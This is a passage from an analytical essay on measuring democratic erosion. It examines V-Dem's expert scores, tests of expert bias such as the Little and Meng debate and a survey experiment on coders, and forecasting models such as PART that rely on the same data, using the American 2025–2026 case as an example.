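Legal specialists were more pessimistic about the rule of law in particular. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) reports that federal judges, elite lawyers and law professors rated it at its lowest level in at least a decade, and respondents complained of politicized law enforcement. On selective prosecution, Bright Line Watch's experts expect that an announced investigation will usually lead to charges but seldom to a conviction. If they are right, selective prosecution works less well in the United States than elsewhere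 because judges and juries still block most convictions. Charges can still harm defendants who win, because they have to pay their lawyers.

### The dispute over the American score

*Liberty Nation*, a conservative site, argues in *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing* that academics' political views drive their ratings. The article criticizes Bright Line Watch rather than V-Dem, but V-Dem also draws mostly on academics. Its best evidence is that the experts' average rating in the winter survey fell from 60 to 56 after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The operation changed nothing about American courts or elections. Military action of this kind does bear on Congress's power over war, but I doubt that accounts for a four-point drop.

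Party clearly matters to how ordinary Americans rate their democracy. In autumn 2025 the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings was the widest on record, according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025). Experts have party loyalties too, and whether these distort their answers to narrow questions like V-Dem's needs to be tested directly.

Part of the fall in legislative constraints is surely ordinary partisanship, since Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2025 and members rarely investigate a president of their own party with much energy. Partisanship cannot explain all of it, because V-Dem puts 2025 at the lowest level in more than 100 years, a period that includes many years of one-party control. It still matters for how one reads the score, because the LDI measures how strong the checks were in a given year, not entrenchment,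 which means how hard the incumbent will be to remove.

Democrats retook both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 midterms, according to *After the 'blue wave,' what is the state of American democracy?* (Willard, 2026). Brendan Nyhan, a co-director of Bright Line Watch, told Langfitt that experts had widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the results, but that this did not happen. Trump said he would accept the results.

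Frances Lee, a political scientist who had predicted a normal midterm, now thinks she was too cautious. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), she points to the second-highest midterm turnout in more than a century and to gerrymandering's failure to protect the party in power. When NPR asked about scholars' concerns, White House spokeswoman Lauren Biss called the report "ridiculous" and said that Trump had done more than any other president to ensure free and fair elections.

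These replies are stronger objections to the experts' forecasts than to V-Dem's score. V-Dem had not claimed that American elections deteriorated in 2025, and it still classed the country as an electoral democracy. Its criticism concerned Congress, the press, the civil service and civil rights, all of which can weaken in the year before a fair election. Levitsky and fellow political scientist Lucan Way went further than V-Dem in an article published the month before the vote, which McFaul (2026) quotes in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*. They wrote that the United States had crossed into "competitive authoritarianism", in which elections are real but unfair. The midterms are evidence against that claim but don't quite refute it, just as Orbán's defeat does not prove his elections were fair.

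How unfair the playing field was is still debatable. CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), from a global alliance of civil society groups, lists the pressures before the vote: aggressive redistricting after courts had weakened the Voting Rights Act, error-prone federal checks of voters' citizenship, attempts to restrict postal voting, and armed agents questioning voters. Levitsky told Langfitt that none of the administration's attempts to gain an advantage worked, and he credited lawyers and the courts.

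The seat counts look more mixed. Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats, but The New Republic's *Democrats Won. Democracy Still Hasn't* (2026) estimates that they would have won 270 to 280 under neutral maps. In Texas, most voters backed Democrats, but the party won only 14 of 38 seats. The magazine sides with the Democrats and barely explains its estimate, though it concedes that Democratic maps in California underrepresent Republicans. Still, it is right that Republicans might have kept the House if the Democratic lead had been narrower. Lee and the magazine are looking at the same maps but disagree about whether a tilt matters in a year when it does not decide the outcome.

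Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, finds that nearly all who voted for Democratic candidates, and 81 percent of those who voted for Republicans, were confident that their own vote had been counted accurately. This finding is about how votes were counted, not how districts were drawn.

V-Dem's experts will score the 2026 election for the report due in March 2027. V-Dem's general item on whether an election was free and fair allows only one answer, so they will have to weigh a clean count against the pressures that came before it. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so any recovery in legislative constraints will first appear in the March 2028 report. If that score climbs straight back toward 0.86, much of the 2025 fall will look like the effect of one party holding every branch. The civil service will be a better guide to lasting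 damage, because an election does not bring back experienced officials or reinstate inspectors general.

### Declines that surfaced years later

The American and Polish cases were fast and conspicuous. Slow cases behave differently, as V-Dem's list of new autocratizing countries for 2025 shows. V-Dem gives the last year before the decline began for each of the ten countries on the list.

| First year of decline | Countries added to the list in 2025 |
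|---|---|
| 2024 | Kuwait, United States |
| 2023 | Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia |
| 2021–2022 | United Kingdom, Italy |
| 2013–2017 | Croatia, Cambodia, Togo |

Kuwait's emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution in 2024, and one year of data was enough to put the country on the list. Croatia's decline began in 2013, but the country took twelve years to qualify. Nord and colleagues explain that Cambodia's marginal yearly losses added up to a substantial loss over a decade.

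V-Dem had flagged six of the ten before 2025, listing them in the previous year's report as watchlist countries or near misses. Recalculation may also explain part of the delay, since a revised score can push an old decline over the threshold when nothing new has happened. Even so, three of the ten had been declining for eight years or more before they met the test, and a donor or forecaster who relied on the list would have waited just as long.

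These delays are for countries that V-Dem did eventually list, so they don't show how many it never will. The four countries above are even less representative. They are familiar because scholars, journalists and judges wrote about the changes as they happened, and the experts who score these countries read that work. Hungary's constitution, Poland's tribunal and the American dismissals all had critics within weeks. If an incumbent in a small country with few specialists changed the audit rules a little each year and remained popular, the changes would have almost no critics, and V-Dem's data for that country could look the same as for a country where nothing had changed.

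## Tests of the experts who score countries

Political scientists have spent several years testing whether V-Dem's experts report declines that did not happen, but they have done much less to test whether the experts miss real ones, which is the error a careful incumbent would try to cause. Most of the tests are responses to an article by Little and Meng, which *PS: Political Science & Politics* published in 2024 with a set of replies.

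### What Little and Meng counted

Little and Meng collected indicators that need little judgement and tracked them in every country each source covered, from 1980 to 2021 or for as long as the data ran. Most of the indicators concern elections. The NELDA dataset records whether the incumbent's party lost and whether opposition parties could compete. The Database of Political Institutions supplies vote shares, seat shares and the number of years a party has held office. Meng's own data record whether constitutions limit presidential terms and set rules for succession and dismissal.

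The share of elections that incumbent parties lost rose between 1980 and 2000 and has shown no clear trend since. Winners' vote shares in presidential elections and seat shares in legislatures have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. In 60 of those cases the leader made a serious attempt to get around it, and 34 succeeded, but such attempts did not become more common over the period. The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

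Little and Meng's index is a simple average of twelve of these indicators, scaled from 0 to 1. It rose steeply at the end of the Cold War and more slowly after 2000, and in 2020 it was close to its highest level. V-Dem's EDI declined modestly over the past decade. Little and Meng's index also falls from about 2018 when they weight countries by population, but that fall depends heavily on India and China.

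Their conclusion is narrower than the headlines it attracted. They write that the evidence is too weak to support the claim of a global decline, not that the claim is false. They accept that democracy has eroded in Hungary and Venezuela. They concede that the world could be getting less democratic only in ways that take judgement to detect, but they call this "an extraordinary claim" and leave the burden of proof with those who make it. "Extraordinary" seems too strong. Varol's cases give a reason to expect this kind of change in some countries, though they can't show that it has become common enough to lower a global average.

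Little and Meng also warn scholars against using the index to score individual countries. Baron and colleagues used it this way when they plotted Türkiye and Brazil, so those two comparisons are weaker evidence about the experts than they first appear.

### Objections to the observable index

In the V-Dem team's reply, Knutsen and colleagues object that countries can get full marks too easily. The Database of Political Institutions rates legislative elections from 1 to 7, and a country gets a 7 if its largest party holds less than 75 percent of the seats. Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in 2010 and Correa's party won 73 percent in 2013, so Hungary and Ecuador would both have earned a 7. An incumbent can therefore gain enough seats to rewrite the constitution without lowering the country's score.

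China is the most embarrassing case. It had a perfect score on the index from 1982 to 2017. That period includes 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, when its EDI was 0.10. Only four of the twelve indicators had data for China, and it easily met all four. Its score fell to 0.75 in 2018 because the government removed the presidential term limit. Türkiye's highest score, 0.95, was for 1980, when the army seized power.

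Little and Meng can answer that they never meant their index for single countries, but its missing data also affect the global average. Knutsen and colleagues find that at least a quarter of the indicators are missing in 43 percent of cases, each covering one country in one year. The gaps are more common where V-Dem records a decline, especially over five years, so the average leans toward finding no change.

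They add that observable measures can become less accurate over time. One test for election fraud examines the second digits in each precinct's results, because officials who invent numbers tend to repeat their favorites. Once researchers publish the test, officials can randomize the digits. An incumbent can likewise consult a public list of observable abuses and switch to abuses that aren't on it, as Little and Meng's own model of leaders predicts.

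The V-Dem team also points out that coders disagree about observable data. When two people coded the same NELDA items, they agreed 83 percent of the time on average, and only 58 percent on the worst item. In their rejoinder, Little and Meng note that V-Dem's codebook separates factual items, which research assistants fill in, from items that experts score. Little and Meng have the stronger argument. The two kinds of items differ in degree, but it is plainly easier to agree on whether the incumbent lost an election than on whether officials are impartial.

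Little and Meng add that none of the critics disputes that incumbents still lose about as often as before, so anyone who believes in a large global decline has to explain why leaders are not staying in power longer. This argument is weaker for a single country, because one entrenched incumbent barely affects the worldwide rate at which incumbents lose.

### Predicting the experts' scores

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues avoid some of these problems in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. They train a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to reproduce existing democracy scores from 26 observable indicators, most of them about elections. This means they don't have to choose the weights themselves. The training data stop before 2000, when few people were talking about democratic backsliding. The model then predicts scores for 167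 countries from 2000 onward, so any change in the experts' mood since then cannot affect the predictions.

The table compares the published and predicted global averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, starting from the year each published average peaked.

| Index | Years | Published average | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's EDI | 2012 to 2022 | 0.531 to 0.494 | 0.533 to 0.542 |
| Freedom House | 2005 to 2022 | 0.586 to 0.526 | 0.607 to 0.641 |
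| Polity | 2015 to 2018 | 0.710 to 0.705 | 0.709 to 0.705 |

The predictions for the EDI and Freedom House peak in 2017 and then fall by about 0.01. Weitzel and colleagues call this a slight decline and suggest that "stasis" describes the period better than backsliding. They are most troubled by the gap between the predictions and Freedom House's scores, which opens around 2006. Freedom House reworded some questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23 at that time, so it may have started to measure something slightly different. The gap with the EDI is much smaller, at most 0.048.

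The model's estimates for Hungary, India and Türkiye, among others, are more optimistic than those of V-Dem's experts. Weitzel and colleagues say that the experts may be too pessimistic, or may know things that the indicators leave out. For Hungary the second explanation is much more plausible, because European courts and election monitors documented many of the changes that the experts marked down. The model learned what decline looks like from the twentieth century, when it often involved banned parties and cancelled elections. If incumbents now prefer audits and friendly newspaper owners, a model trained on the older methods will predict little change.

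Weitzel and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that if a government had compromised the media, its party would do better at the next election, and the model would reflect that. If the party does no better, they doubt the violation mattered much. This is a reasonable test for the outcome of an election, but if an incumbent captured the newspapers early in a term, the indicators would not change until the next vote. They would not change even then if he needed the friendly coverage just to keep his previous vote share.

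### Searching for gloomy experts

If alarming news coverage makes experts too pessimistic, the experts most involved in the subject should be the most pessimistic. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues look for this pattern in 19 waves of surveys by Bright Line Watch, which emails about 10,000 political scientists at American universities and usually gets between 500 and 1,000 replies. Most of the researchers belong to Bright Line Watch, and they acknowledge that if alarm about democracy is a problem, they may be part of it.

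Experts who answered many survey waves rated American democracy about the same as those who answered once or twice. In October 2022, political scientists who posted about American democracy on Twitter at least once a week gave it 66 out of 100. Those who used Twitter but posted less about the subject gave it 68, and those who did not use Twitter gave it 65. The weekly posters were more pessimistic about its future than either of the other groups, but only the difference from the other Twitter users was statistically significant.

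In the summer of 2023, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues asked 544 respondents about V-Dem, using questions they had designed with Little and Meng. V-Dem had invited 60 of the respondents to serve as coders, and 44 had accepted. The invited experts rated democracy higher than the others did in all of the 13 countries except Türkiye. Respondents who had worked for V-Dem, or said they would if asked, gave higher ratings than the rest in all 13. V-Dem does not seem to attract pessimists, at least among American academics.

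Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that all of these comparisons check experts against other experts, and so cannot reveal an error that every expert shares. They also note that their surveys began only in 2017, after the period when Little and Meng suspect the bias started, and that too few V-Dem coders rated their own country for a useful comparison.

Expert ratings can be compared with the public's, though the public is a poor benchmark. Experts have consistently rated American democracy about ten points higher than the public does. Their ratings of 30 specific principles have a correlation of about 0.80 with Democrats' ratings, and this has hardly changed since 2017. The correlation with Republicans' ratings fell sharply between 2019 and late 2020 and has partly recovered. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues offer two explanations for the closer match with Democrats: university faculty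 lean heavily Democratic, or Democrats judged the principles more accurately. They say the second would be difficult to establish.

Knutsen and colleagues looked in V-Dem's data for signs that the experts' mood had changed. General gloom should lower scores fairly evenly, but from 2012 to 2022 more than 100 countries had no statistically clear change in the EDI. Where the score did fall, items on elections were the least likely to decline, while items on censorship, free expression and civil society often did. This unevenness is good evidence against general gloom, but weaker evidence against gloom that affects mainly the vaguer items.

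Another of their tests relies on V-Dem letting experts change old answers when they return each year. An expert who had become stricter should lower earlier scores that now seemed too generous. The V-Dem team compared the 2019 and 2023 releases for the 23 expert-scored items in the EDI. Fewer than 1.4 percent of experts had changed their scores on any item, and those who did had not systematically lowered them. A longer comparison, starting from the 2015 release, gave similar results.

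The political scientist Nils Weidmann examined whether recent events affect experts' scores. According to Little and Meng's summary, he found no evidence that experts who score a country after particular events are more pessimistic.

Little and Meng also suggested that many coders live in the United States and may let American worries affect how they score other countries. This suggestion does not fit V-Dem well, since most of its experts are citizens or residents of the country they score. Gorokhovskaia (2024), a research director at Freedom House, disputes the suggestion on Freedom House's behalf in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*.

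In their rejoinder, Little and Meng welcome these checks but say that none of them directly tests for a bias that all experts share and that changes over time. They are right, and the V-Dem team concedes that if every expert on a country became stricter in the same years, its statistical model probably could not correct for it. Little and Meng compare the problem to an unmeasured cause in a statistical study, which no number of control variables can rule out. They also complain of double standards, because Weitzel and colleagues call the recent changes "miniscule" yet say their results validate the conventional wisdom. The complaint is fair, but a change too small to distinguish from zero also does not show that nothing happened.

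### An experiment on V-Dem's coders

In 2024, V-Dem's experts could take an optional five-minute survey after their usual work. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 334 of them. Five of the paper's six authors had also signed the V-Dem team's reply to Little and Meng. But they registered their main analyses in advance, so they could not choose a favorable one afterward, and they took comments on the design from Little and Meng.

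The survey had four questions, each with five answers from "substantially declined" to "substantially increased". It asked about democracy around the world over the past decade, democracy in the coder's main country, restaurant quality in that country, and global democracy over the next ten years. About half of the coders, chosen at random, answered the question about past global trends first. The others answered it after the two questions about their own country. If global pessimism affects how experts see their own country, a reminder of the global trend should make them rate that country lower. The restaurant question tests whether the reminder also affects judgements unrelated to democracy.

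Of the V-Dem coders surveyed, 88 percent thought that global democracy had declined over the past decade, and 68 percent expected it to decline over the next. Coders who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country. Either view could have influenced the other, because someone who has watched one country decline may assume that others are declining too.

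The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 (every coder chose "substantially declined") to 1 (every coder chose "substantially increased").

| Rating of own country | Own country first | Global question first | Difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.11 to 0.02 |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |

The global question lowered restaurant ratings by a statistically significant amount, but the change in democracy ratings was small enough to be due to chance. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their general mood from affecting their judgments of the subject they know best.

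That reading is plausible, but their data do not establish it. Scores dropped for both democracy and restaurants, and Marquardt and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects either. One step on the answer scale is worth 0.25, so a drop of 0.04 is equivalent to about one coder in six choosing the next answer down. A drop of 0.11, the lower end of the interval, is equivalent to nearly half of them doing so.

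The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect reliably, although the experiment does make a large effect unlikely. Marquardt and colleagues calculated after the survey that a true difference of 0.10 would have produced a significant result 87 percent of the time, but a difference of 0.05 only 34 percent of the time.

Only 334 of the 1,681 eligible coders, about a fifth, volunteered to take part. Marquardt and colleagues found that the volunteers were no more likely than other coders to cover a country in decline, and no more negative in their V-Dem scores, though coders without a doctorate were less likely to take part. These findings are reassuring, but checks of this kind cannot show whether the volunteers were more confident in their own objectivity than the other coders.

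The weak prompt is a more serious limitation. It gave coders no new information and only reminded them of a decline that nearly all of them already believed in. Meng raised this point with the authors, who answer that a prompt able to change opinions about restaurants can't have been negligible. But the bias that Little and Meng describe would have built up over years of reading the news, so both halves of the sample would already have had it. Random assignment can't remove that shared bias, so the experiment measures only the effect of one more reminder.

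The survey asked coders for an "immediate reaction" to a broad question, whereas V-Dem's own items are narrow. To see whether pessimism affects V-Dem scores, Marquardt and colleagues compared the survey answers with changes in the same coders' scores for their main country between 2012 and 2023. For items in the LDI, the most cheerful view of the country was associated with a score change 0.16 higher than the gloomiest view, on a scale from −1 to 1. For views of the past global trend, the difference was 0.09. Coders seem to rely more on their knowledge of the country than on what they think about the world.

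Marquardt and colleagues then simulated panels with different outlooks. A panel as pessimistic about the past global trend as the real one would record a median change of −0.03, and an equally optimistic panel would record 0.04. They describe this gap as about 3 percent of the scale and conclude that pessimism plays at most a minor role.

However, the average change these coders recorded on the same items was also only −0.03. Their average answer about the past global trend was 0.18, where 0.50 is neutral. If the 0.09 association were entirely causal, neutral coders would have scored the change about 0.03 higher (0.32 × 0.09), which would have erased the average decline. The association is surely not entirely causal, since some coders will be gloomy about the world because they know how badly things have gone in their own country. But an effect that is small relative to the whole scale can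 still be large relative to the disputed global trend.

A bias of a few hundredths would explain almost none of a large decline, such as the 0.45 fall in Hungary's LDI. Lawful entrenchment confined to the administration is harder to judge, because it may lower the LDI by as little as 0.003, far less than the biases these tests could detect.

### Testing for declines that experts miss

Suppose a tax office secretly targets opposition donors, and none of the five experts who score the country hears of it, so they all leave their scores on the public administration item unchanged. The tests described above would then give these results.

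| Test | If experts exaggerate decline | If all the experts miss a hidden power grab |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the most engaged experts with the others | The engaged experts may give lower ratings | No difference |
| Look for experts who revise old scores | Experts lower their earlier scores | No revisions |
| Ask about global trends first | Ratings of the expert's own country fall | No difference |
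| Predict scores from observable facts | Published scores fall below the predictions | Published and predicted scores both stay level |

A perfectly accurate panel would also produce every result in the right-hand column. The V-Dem team's reports of no sign of bias are therefore evidence that the experts are not inventing declines, but almost no evidence about whether they miss real ones.

Some existing data bear on missed decline. Fewer than 1.4 percent of experts change old scores, which counts against the idea that they have grown more pessimistic but also means that they seldom correct the record. Secret conduct often comes to light years later, through a court case or a change of government. If experts regularly went back and marked down the years concerned, the V-Dem team would have found more downward revisions than it did. Either little of importance emerged between 2015 and 2023,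 or the experts did not revise their scores to reflect it. Changes to V-Dem's past scores probably come mostly from newly recruited experts and from the yearly recalculation.

Weitzel and colleagues' predictions could also help find declines that the experts missed. They concentrate on countries where the experts are gloomier than the model, as Little and Meng's argument requires. A missed decline might show the opposite pattern, with the facts worsening while the published score holds steady. They mention in passing that their model is more pessimistic than Freedom House about Costa Rica and Namibia. This may mean nothing, because a popular party that keeps winning easily would also lower the prediction, but researchers could ask people who know the country about such cases. The method would still miss a power grab that has not yet affected an election.

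The most direct test would be to score past years again after secret conduct has come to light. Researchers would pick a year with original V-Dem scores on record, say 2017, and recruit two new panels at random from the same pool of specialists. One panel would get only the material that was public in 2017. The other would also get files the government has since released, such as audit decisions with the owners' political donations. Both would answer the public administration item for 2017.

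For example, the original panel might average 3.0 on the scale from 0 to 4, the uninformed new panel 2.8 and the informed new panel 2.2. The difference of 0.6 between the new panels estimates how much the hidden conduct should have lowered the original score. The other 0.2 reflects hindsight, stricter standards or the different people on the panel. Without the uninformed panel, a researcher would wrongly count all 0.8 as missed decline. The estimate might still be too low, because specialists asked to ignore what they have read about the scandal will not fully succeed.

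V-Dem already has data for a rougher version of this test. Knutsen and colleagues report that since 2020 it has asked new experts on recent years to score selected earlier dates as well, going back to 1900. Someone who joined in 2024 and scored 2013 knew things that the original experts could not have known. V-Dem publishes each expert's answers, so a researcher could compare the two sets of scores for countries where hidden conduct has since come to light and for similar countries where it has not. The newer experts may be stricter scorers, but that should affect both groups about equally.

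Hungary and Poland are obvious candidates for the full test, because voters in both have removed the government whose records the test would use. But a new government has reasons to release the worst files first, so researchers would need a random sample of audits and license decisions, not files chosen by ministers. They would also need several countries to have enough experts, including some countries where the files show nothing improper, so that the experts don't learn to treat being given a file as a sign of wrongdoing.

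Even a well-run test of this kind would leave out countries where the incumbent is still in office, because his administration would have to hand over the records. The test could examine only cases where entrenchment had failed, and the experts may have missed more in countries where it succeeded.

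## Forecasting models: what they take in and what they predict

Anything the experts miss is also missing from the data that forecasters use. V-Dem's own forecasts are a clear example, because its data supply much of the models' input and also define the event they predict.

### V-Dem's forecast of regime transitions

*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) describes a model called Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART). An adverse regime transition is a fall from one year to the next on the four-step regime scale, such as from liberal to electoral democracy. PART estimates the probability of at least one such fall in the next two years for each of 169 countries.

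To train the model, the forecasters prepare one row of data for every country and year since 1970, more than 7,000 rows. The row for Poland in 2014 would hold several hundred facts about the country and a label, which is 1 if Poland fell a step in 2015 or 2016 and 0 if it did not. An algorithm looks for combinations of facts that tended to come before a 1. The forecasters then give the trained model a country's facts for the latest year, and it returns the probability that the country will fall a step in the next two years.

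According to V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, the 2022–2023 edition used over 400 variables from V-Dem's dataset, United Nations figures on GDP and population, and databases on coups, armed conflict and the political power of ethnic groups. PART averages the predictions of three algorithms, weighting them equally. The first adds up weighted predictors and shrinks the weights of the less useful ones. The second is a random forest, and the third builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

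V-Dem tested the method by training it on data up to 2009, forecasting 2011 and 2012 from the 2010 data, then adding a year and repeating. Given a random case that led to a transition and a random one that did not, the model assigned the first a higher risk about 85 percent of the time. The share of its alarms that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser alarm levels, was 0.45, compared with 0.04 for a forecast that gave every country the same risk. Many alarms are still false because only about seven of the 169 countries have a transition in a typical two-year window. The tests also used the 2022 release throughout, not the rougher scores that a forecaster would have had in 2010.

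V-Dem warns that the models are so complex that they cannot easily show which variables drive a prediction, and it publishes the trends of selected indices only as description. In *The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)*, Ferrari (2020) uses these trends to describe falling scores for civil liberties, free expression and equality before the law in Nicaragua. The model gave Nicaragua, an electoral autocracy, a 10 percent chance of becoming a closed autocracy in 2019 or 2020. This was the country's highest risk since 2011, and it was high for PART, where three quarters of risk scores lie between 3.8 and 5.6 percent.

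The model may give little early warning of lawful entrenchment. In Nicaragua, President Daniel Ortega removed term limits by constitutional amendment in 2014, but the model's estimate peaked only after the authorities had barred opposition parties from the 2016 election and police had killed protesters in 2018.

### The same scores at both ends

Whether a lawful power grab can count as a transition depends on the country's starting regime type. An incumbent who captures the courts can turn a liberal democracy into an electoral democracy. In an electoral democracy, he could capture the courts, the prosecutors and the tax office without causing a transition, provided he left elections, expression and association alone. In an electoral autocracy such as Türkiye, only ending multiparty elections for the executive would count. A closed autocracy is already in the lowest category.

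The scale also records all falls in the same way. In 2025 the United States dropped a step after losing 0.18 on the LDI in one year. Zambia also dropped a step, but only into what Nord and colleagues call the "grey zone" around the boundary between categories. PART would count each as one transition. A model can therefore get some of its accuracy from identifying countries just above a boundary.

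V-Dem's other forecast comes closer to covering lawful entrenchment. *2022-2023 Forecasts*, by Beger, Maxwell and Morgan, divides democratic life into six "spaces", each measured with one V-Dem index, and defines a closing event as a yearly fall that reaches a threshold set for that space. The "individual" space uses the equality component, which contains the public administration item. The "governing" space covers checks by courts and legislatures, including their oversight of the bureaucracy. But even a large drop in the public administration item barely moves the equality component, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also count a lot of ordinary fluctuation. As with V-Dem's episodes, an incumbent who spreads the damage over a decade may never cause a yearly fall large enough to count.

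The table shows what happens when the predictors or the target stay flat.

| Predictors | Target | Forecast | How a test scores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Moves | High | Correct warning | Hungary, whose scores fell for years before it became an electoral autocracy |
| Move | Flat | High | False alarm | An electoral democracy whose courts weaken while its elections stay clean |
| Flat | Moves | Low | Miss | A coup in a country that looked stable |
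| Flat | Flat | Low | Correct | A quiet country, or one whose incumbent has secretly captured the tax office |

When a country's predictors and its recorded outcome both stay flat, the test cannot distinguish a healthy country from a captured one, so it never counts the captured one as an error. Suppose seven countries have recorded transitions and the model flags ten countries, including five of the seven. Its published record would show that it caught 71 percent of transitions, with five false alarms. Now suppose that five more countries had power grabs that no expert noticed, and that two of the ten flagged countries were among them. The model then caught seven of twelve, or 58 percent, with three false alarms. If all five had flat predictors and the model flagged none of them, it caught only five of the twelve, or 42 percent.

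Power grabs that the indices miss also impair training, because they are labeled 0 in the data. If an early sign, such as a change in staffing rules, came before several of them, the algorithm will treat that sign as harmless.

A model can also appear to have predicted a decline that never took place. If a country's experts grow gloomier over several years, their early pessimism will predict their later pessimism. Part of PART's accuracy must reflect how well the experts' past answers predict their future ones.

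Forecasting models can rely less on the democracy indices for their inputs by using predictors from outside them. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article published by the American Federation of Teachers, reports that income inequality was consistently related to democratic erosion in more than 100 statistical models, while some factors that predict coups mattered less. Inequality doesn't depend on democracy experts' judgments, so it could signal danger while index scores were still flat. But it changes slowly, so it is better for identifying vulnerable countries than for predicting the year in which an incumbent will act. The researchers still needed a list of democracies that had eroded before they could fit any model.

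### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

V-Dem's two dashboards end with 2022–2023, so V-Dem published no PART estimate for the American transition of 2025. A forecast for 2025 and 2026 would have used the scores for 2024, when the American LDI had slipped by only about 0.04. Those scores came out in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, but the model could not have used anything he had done by then. The slip in 2024 might have raised the probability a little, but the predictors contained almost no sign of a fall more than four times as large.

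In its 2025 report, V-Dem introduced a watchlist of countries with early signs of change. Slovakia, Slovenia and Cyprus were among the seven that seemed to be deteriorating. A year later, Slovakia and Slovenia had joined the list of autocratizing countries. Cyprus was on the new watchlist, along with Bulgaria, Namibia, Portugal and Vanuatu, according to the advocacy group Democracy Without Borders. That is a respectable start, but the watchlist picks out countries already close to the threshold for an episode, so it mostly projects forward declines that the experts have begun to record. Namibia stands out because Weitzel and colleagues' model of observable facts also gave a worse assessment of it than Freedom House did.

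Other current forecasts have different targets. *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025* (Randahl, Leis and Gåsste, 2025) combines V-Dem data with World Bank indicators and a dataset on digital societies to forecast electoral violence for the Kofi Annan Foundation. An incumbent who wins peacefully because his rivals can't raise money may get a low risk score, which would be correct because the score measures the risk of violence. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* draws on a record of more than 2,000 regime changes over 230 years, which avoids V-Dem's regime scale, and gives monthly forecasts for up to three years ahead. It has separate forecasts for four kinds of breakdown: coups, self-coups, popular uprisings and liberalization led by the incumbent. None of these fits a leader who keeps winning elections while he weakens the checks on his power.

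### News, surveys and administrative records

News reports arrive much faster than yearly scores. Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text*, look for three kinds of event in more than 170 countries: coups, irregular extensions of term limits, and the weakening of the judiciary. They convert each headline into numbers, which are similar for headlines with similar meanings, and measure how close it is to sample headlines for each kind of event. They then use monthly totals for each country, partly checked by hand, to make a forecast for the next 12 months. Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* summarizes tests that run to October 2025 and reports that the method works better than keyword searches and is especially useful for attacks on courts, which have no standard vocabulary.

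*BSE Forecasting Session2*, the slides for a lecture on the project, is more cautious. It claims that the method works for coups and gives good results for term limits, but calls the task "very difficult" and predicts that human coding will remain important. Coups and term limits are the easier cases because journalists are unlikely to miss them. A bill on judges' retirement would probably make a headline somewhere, but a new rule for selecting tax audits may not. Even if it did, the researchers would need a sample headline for that kind of event before the method could recognize it.

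Using domestic newspapers helps with small stories. DevLab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, collects thousands of articles a month from domestic and foreign outlets, sorts them into categories such as civic space events, and forecasts changes over the coming months. But incumbents tend to capture the domestic press first. If businessmen friendly to the incumbent buy the newspapers that used to report on harassment, the monthly count could fall even as harassment rose.

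People who code events by hand can allow for some of this. Coders using the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED ACE Codebook* (2025) record the month, actor, target and source of each event, and mark reports they could not confirm. International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes monthly reports on 29 aspects of democracy, for which analysts read thousands of documents and contact experts in the country where needed. These reports could alert a forecaster months before the yearly scores come out, though someone still has to decide how much each event matters.

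Adding up events can mislead. Nord and colleagues cite the Trump Action Tracker, which had logged 2,651 actions and statements by the time of their report, 172 of them under "hollowing the state". A dismissal that disables an oversight office and an angry remark about judges can each add one to the total. Without a count made by the same rules for earlier presidents, no one can say how far above normal the total is.

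Expert surveys repeated within the year can register a sudden change quickly, as Bright Line Watch's did in early 2025. The group also asks experts for the probability of specific bad events, and these forecasts tend to be too high. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* suggests correcting them by grouping past predictions by probability and checking how often the events happened. If events that the experts put at about 30 percent happened 15 percent of the time, a reader could treat a new 30 percent as 15. This assumes the experts are always pessimistic to the same degree. If they exaggerated in calm years but are right this time, the correction will turn an accurate 30 percent into 15.

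Administrative records could give the earliest warning, because they track the things an incumbent has to change first. A weekly count of vacant inspector posts would have shown the American dismissals of 2025 immediately. Prosecution and audit rates take longer to show a change. Suppose tax inspectors normally audit 2 percent of business owners each year, and 5,000 owners have given money to the governing party and 5,000 to the opposition. If the rate for opposition donors rises to 3 percent, inspectors will audit 150 of them and 100 governing-party donors, a gap about three times what chance would normally produce. With only 200 donors on each side, the same change gives six audits against four, a gap that could easily be chance. These rates can therefore reveal a campaign against a large group, but not the prosecution of a dozen carefully chosen people.

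The same records can also make an effort to restore democracy look like a purge. A government that takes over from an entrenched party may dismiss loyalist officials and prosecute former ministers for corruption, which will raise the counts of dismissals and political prosecutions. An algorithm trained on those counts could give Poland a worse forecast after 2023 than before. To avoid this, a forecaster would need to know who replaced the dismissed officials and whether the courts upheld the charges. Assessing that requires the kind of judgment that forecasters hoped to avoid by using the records.

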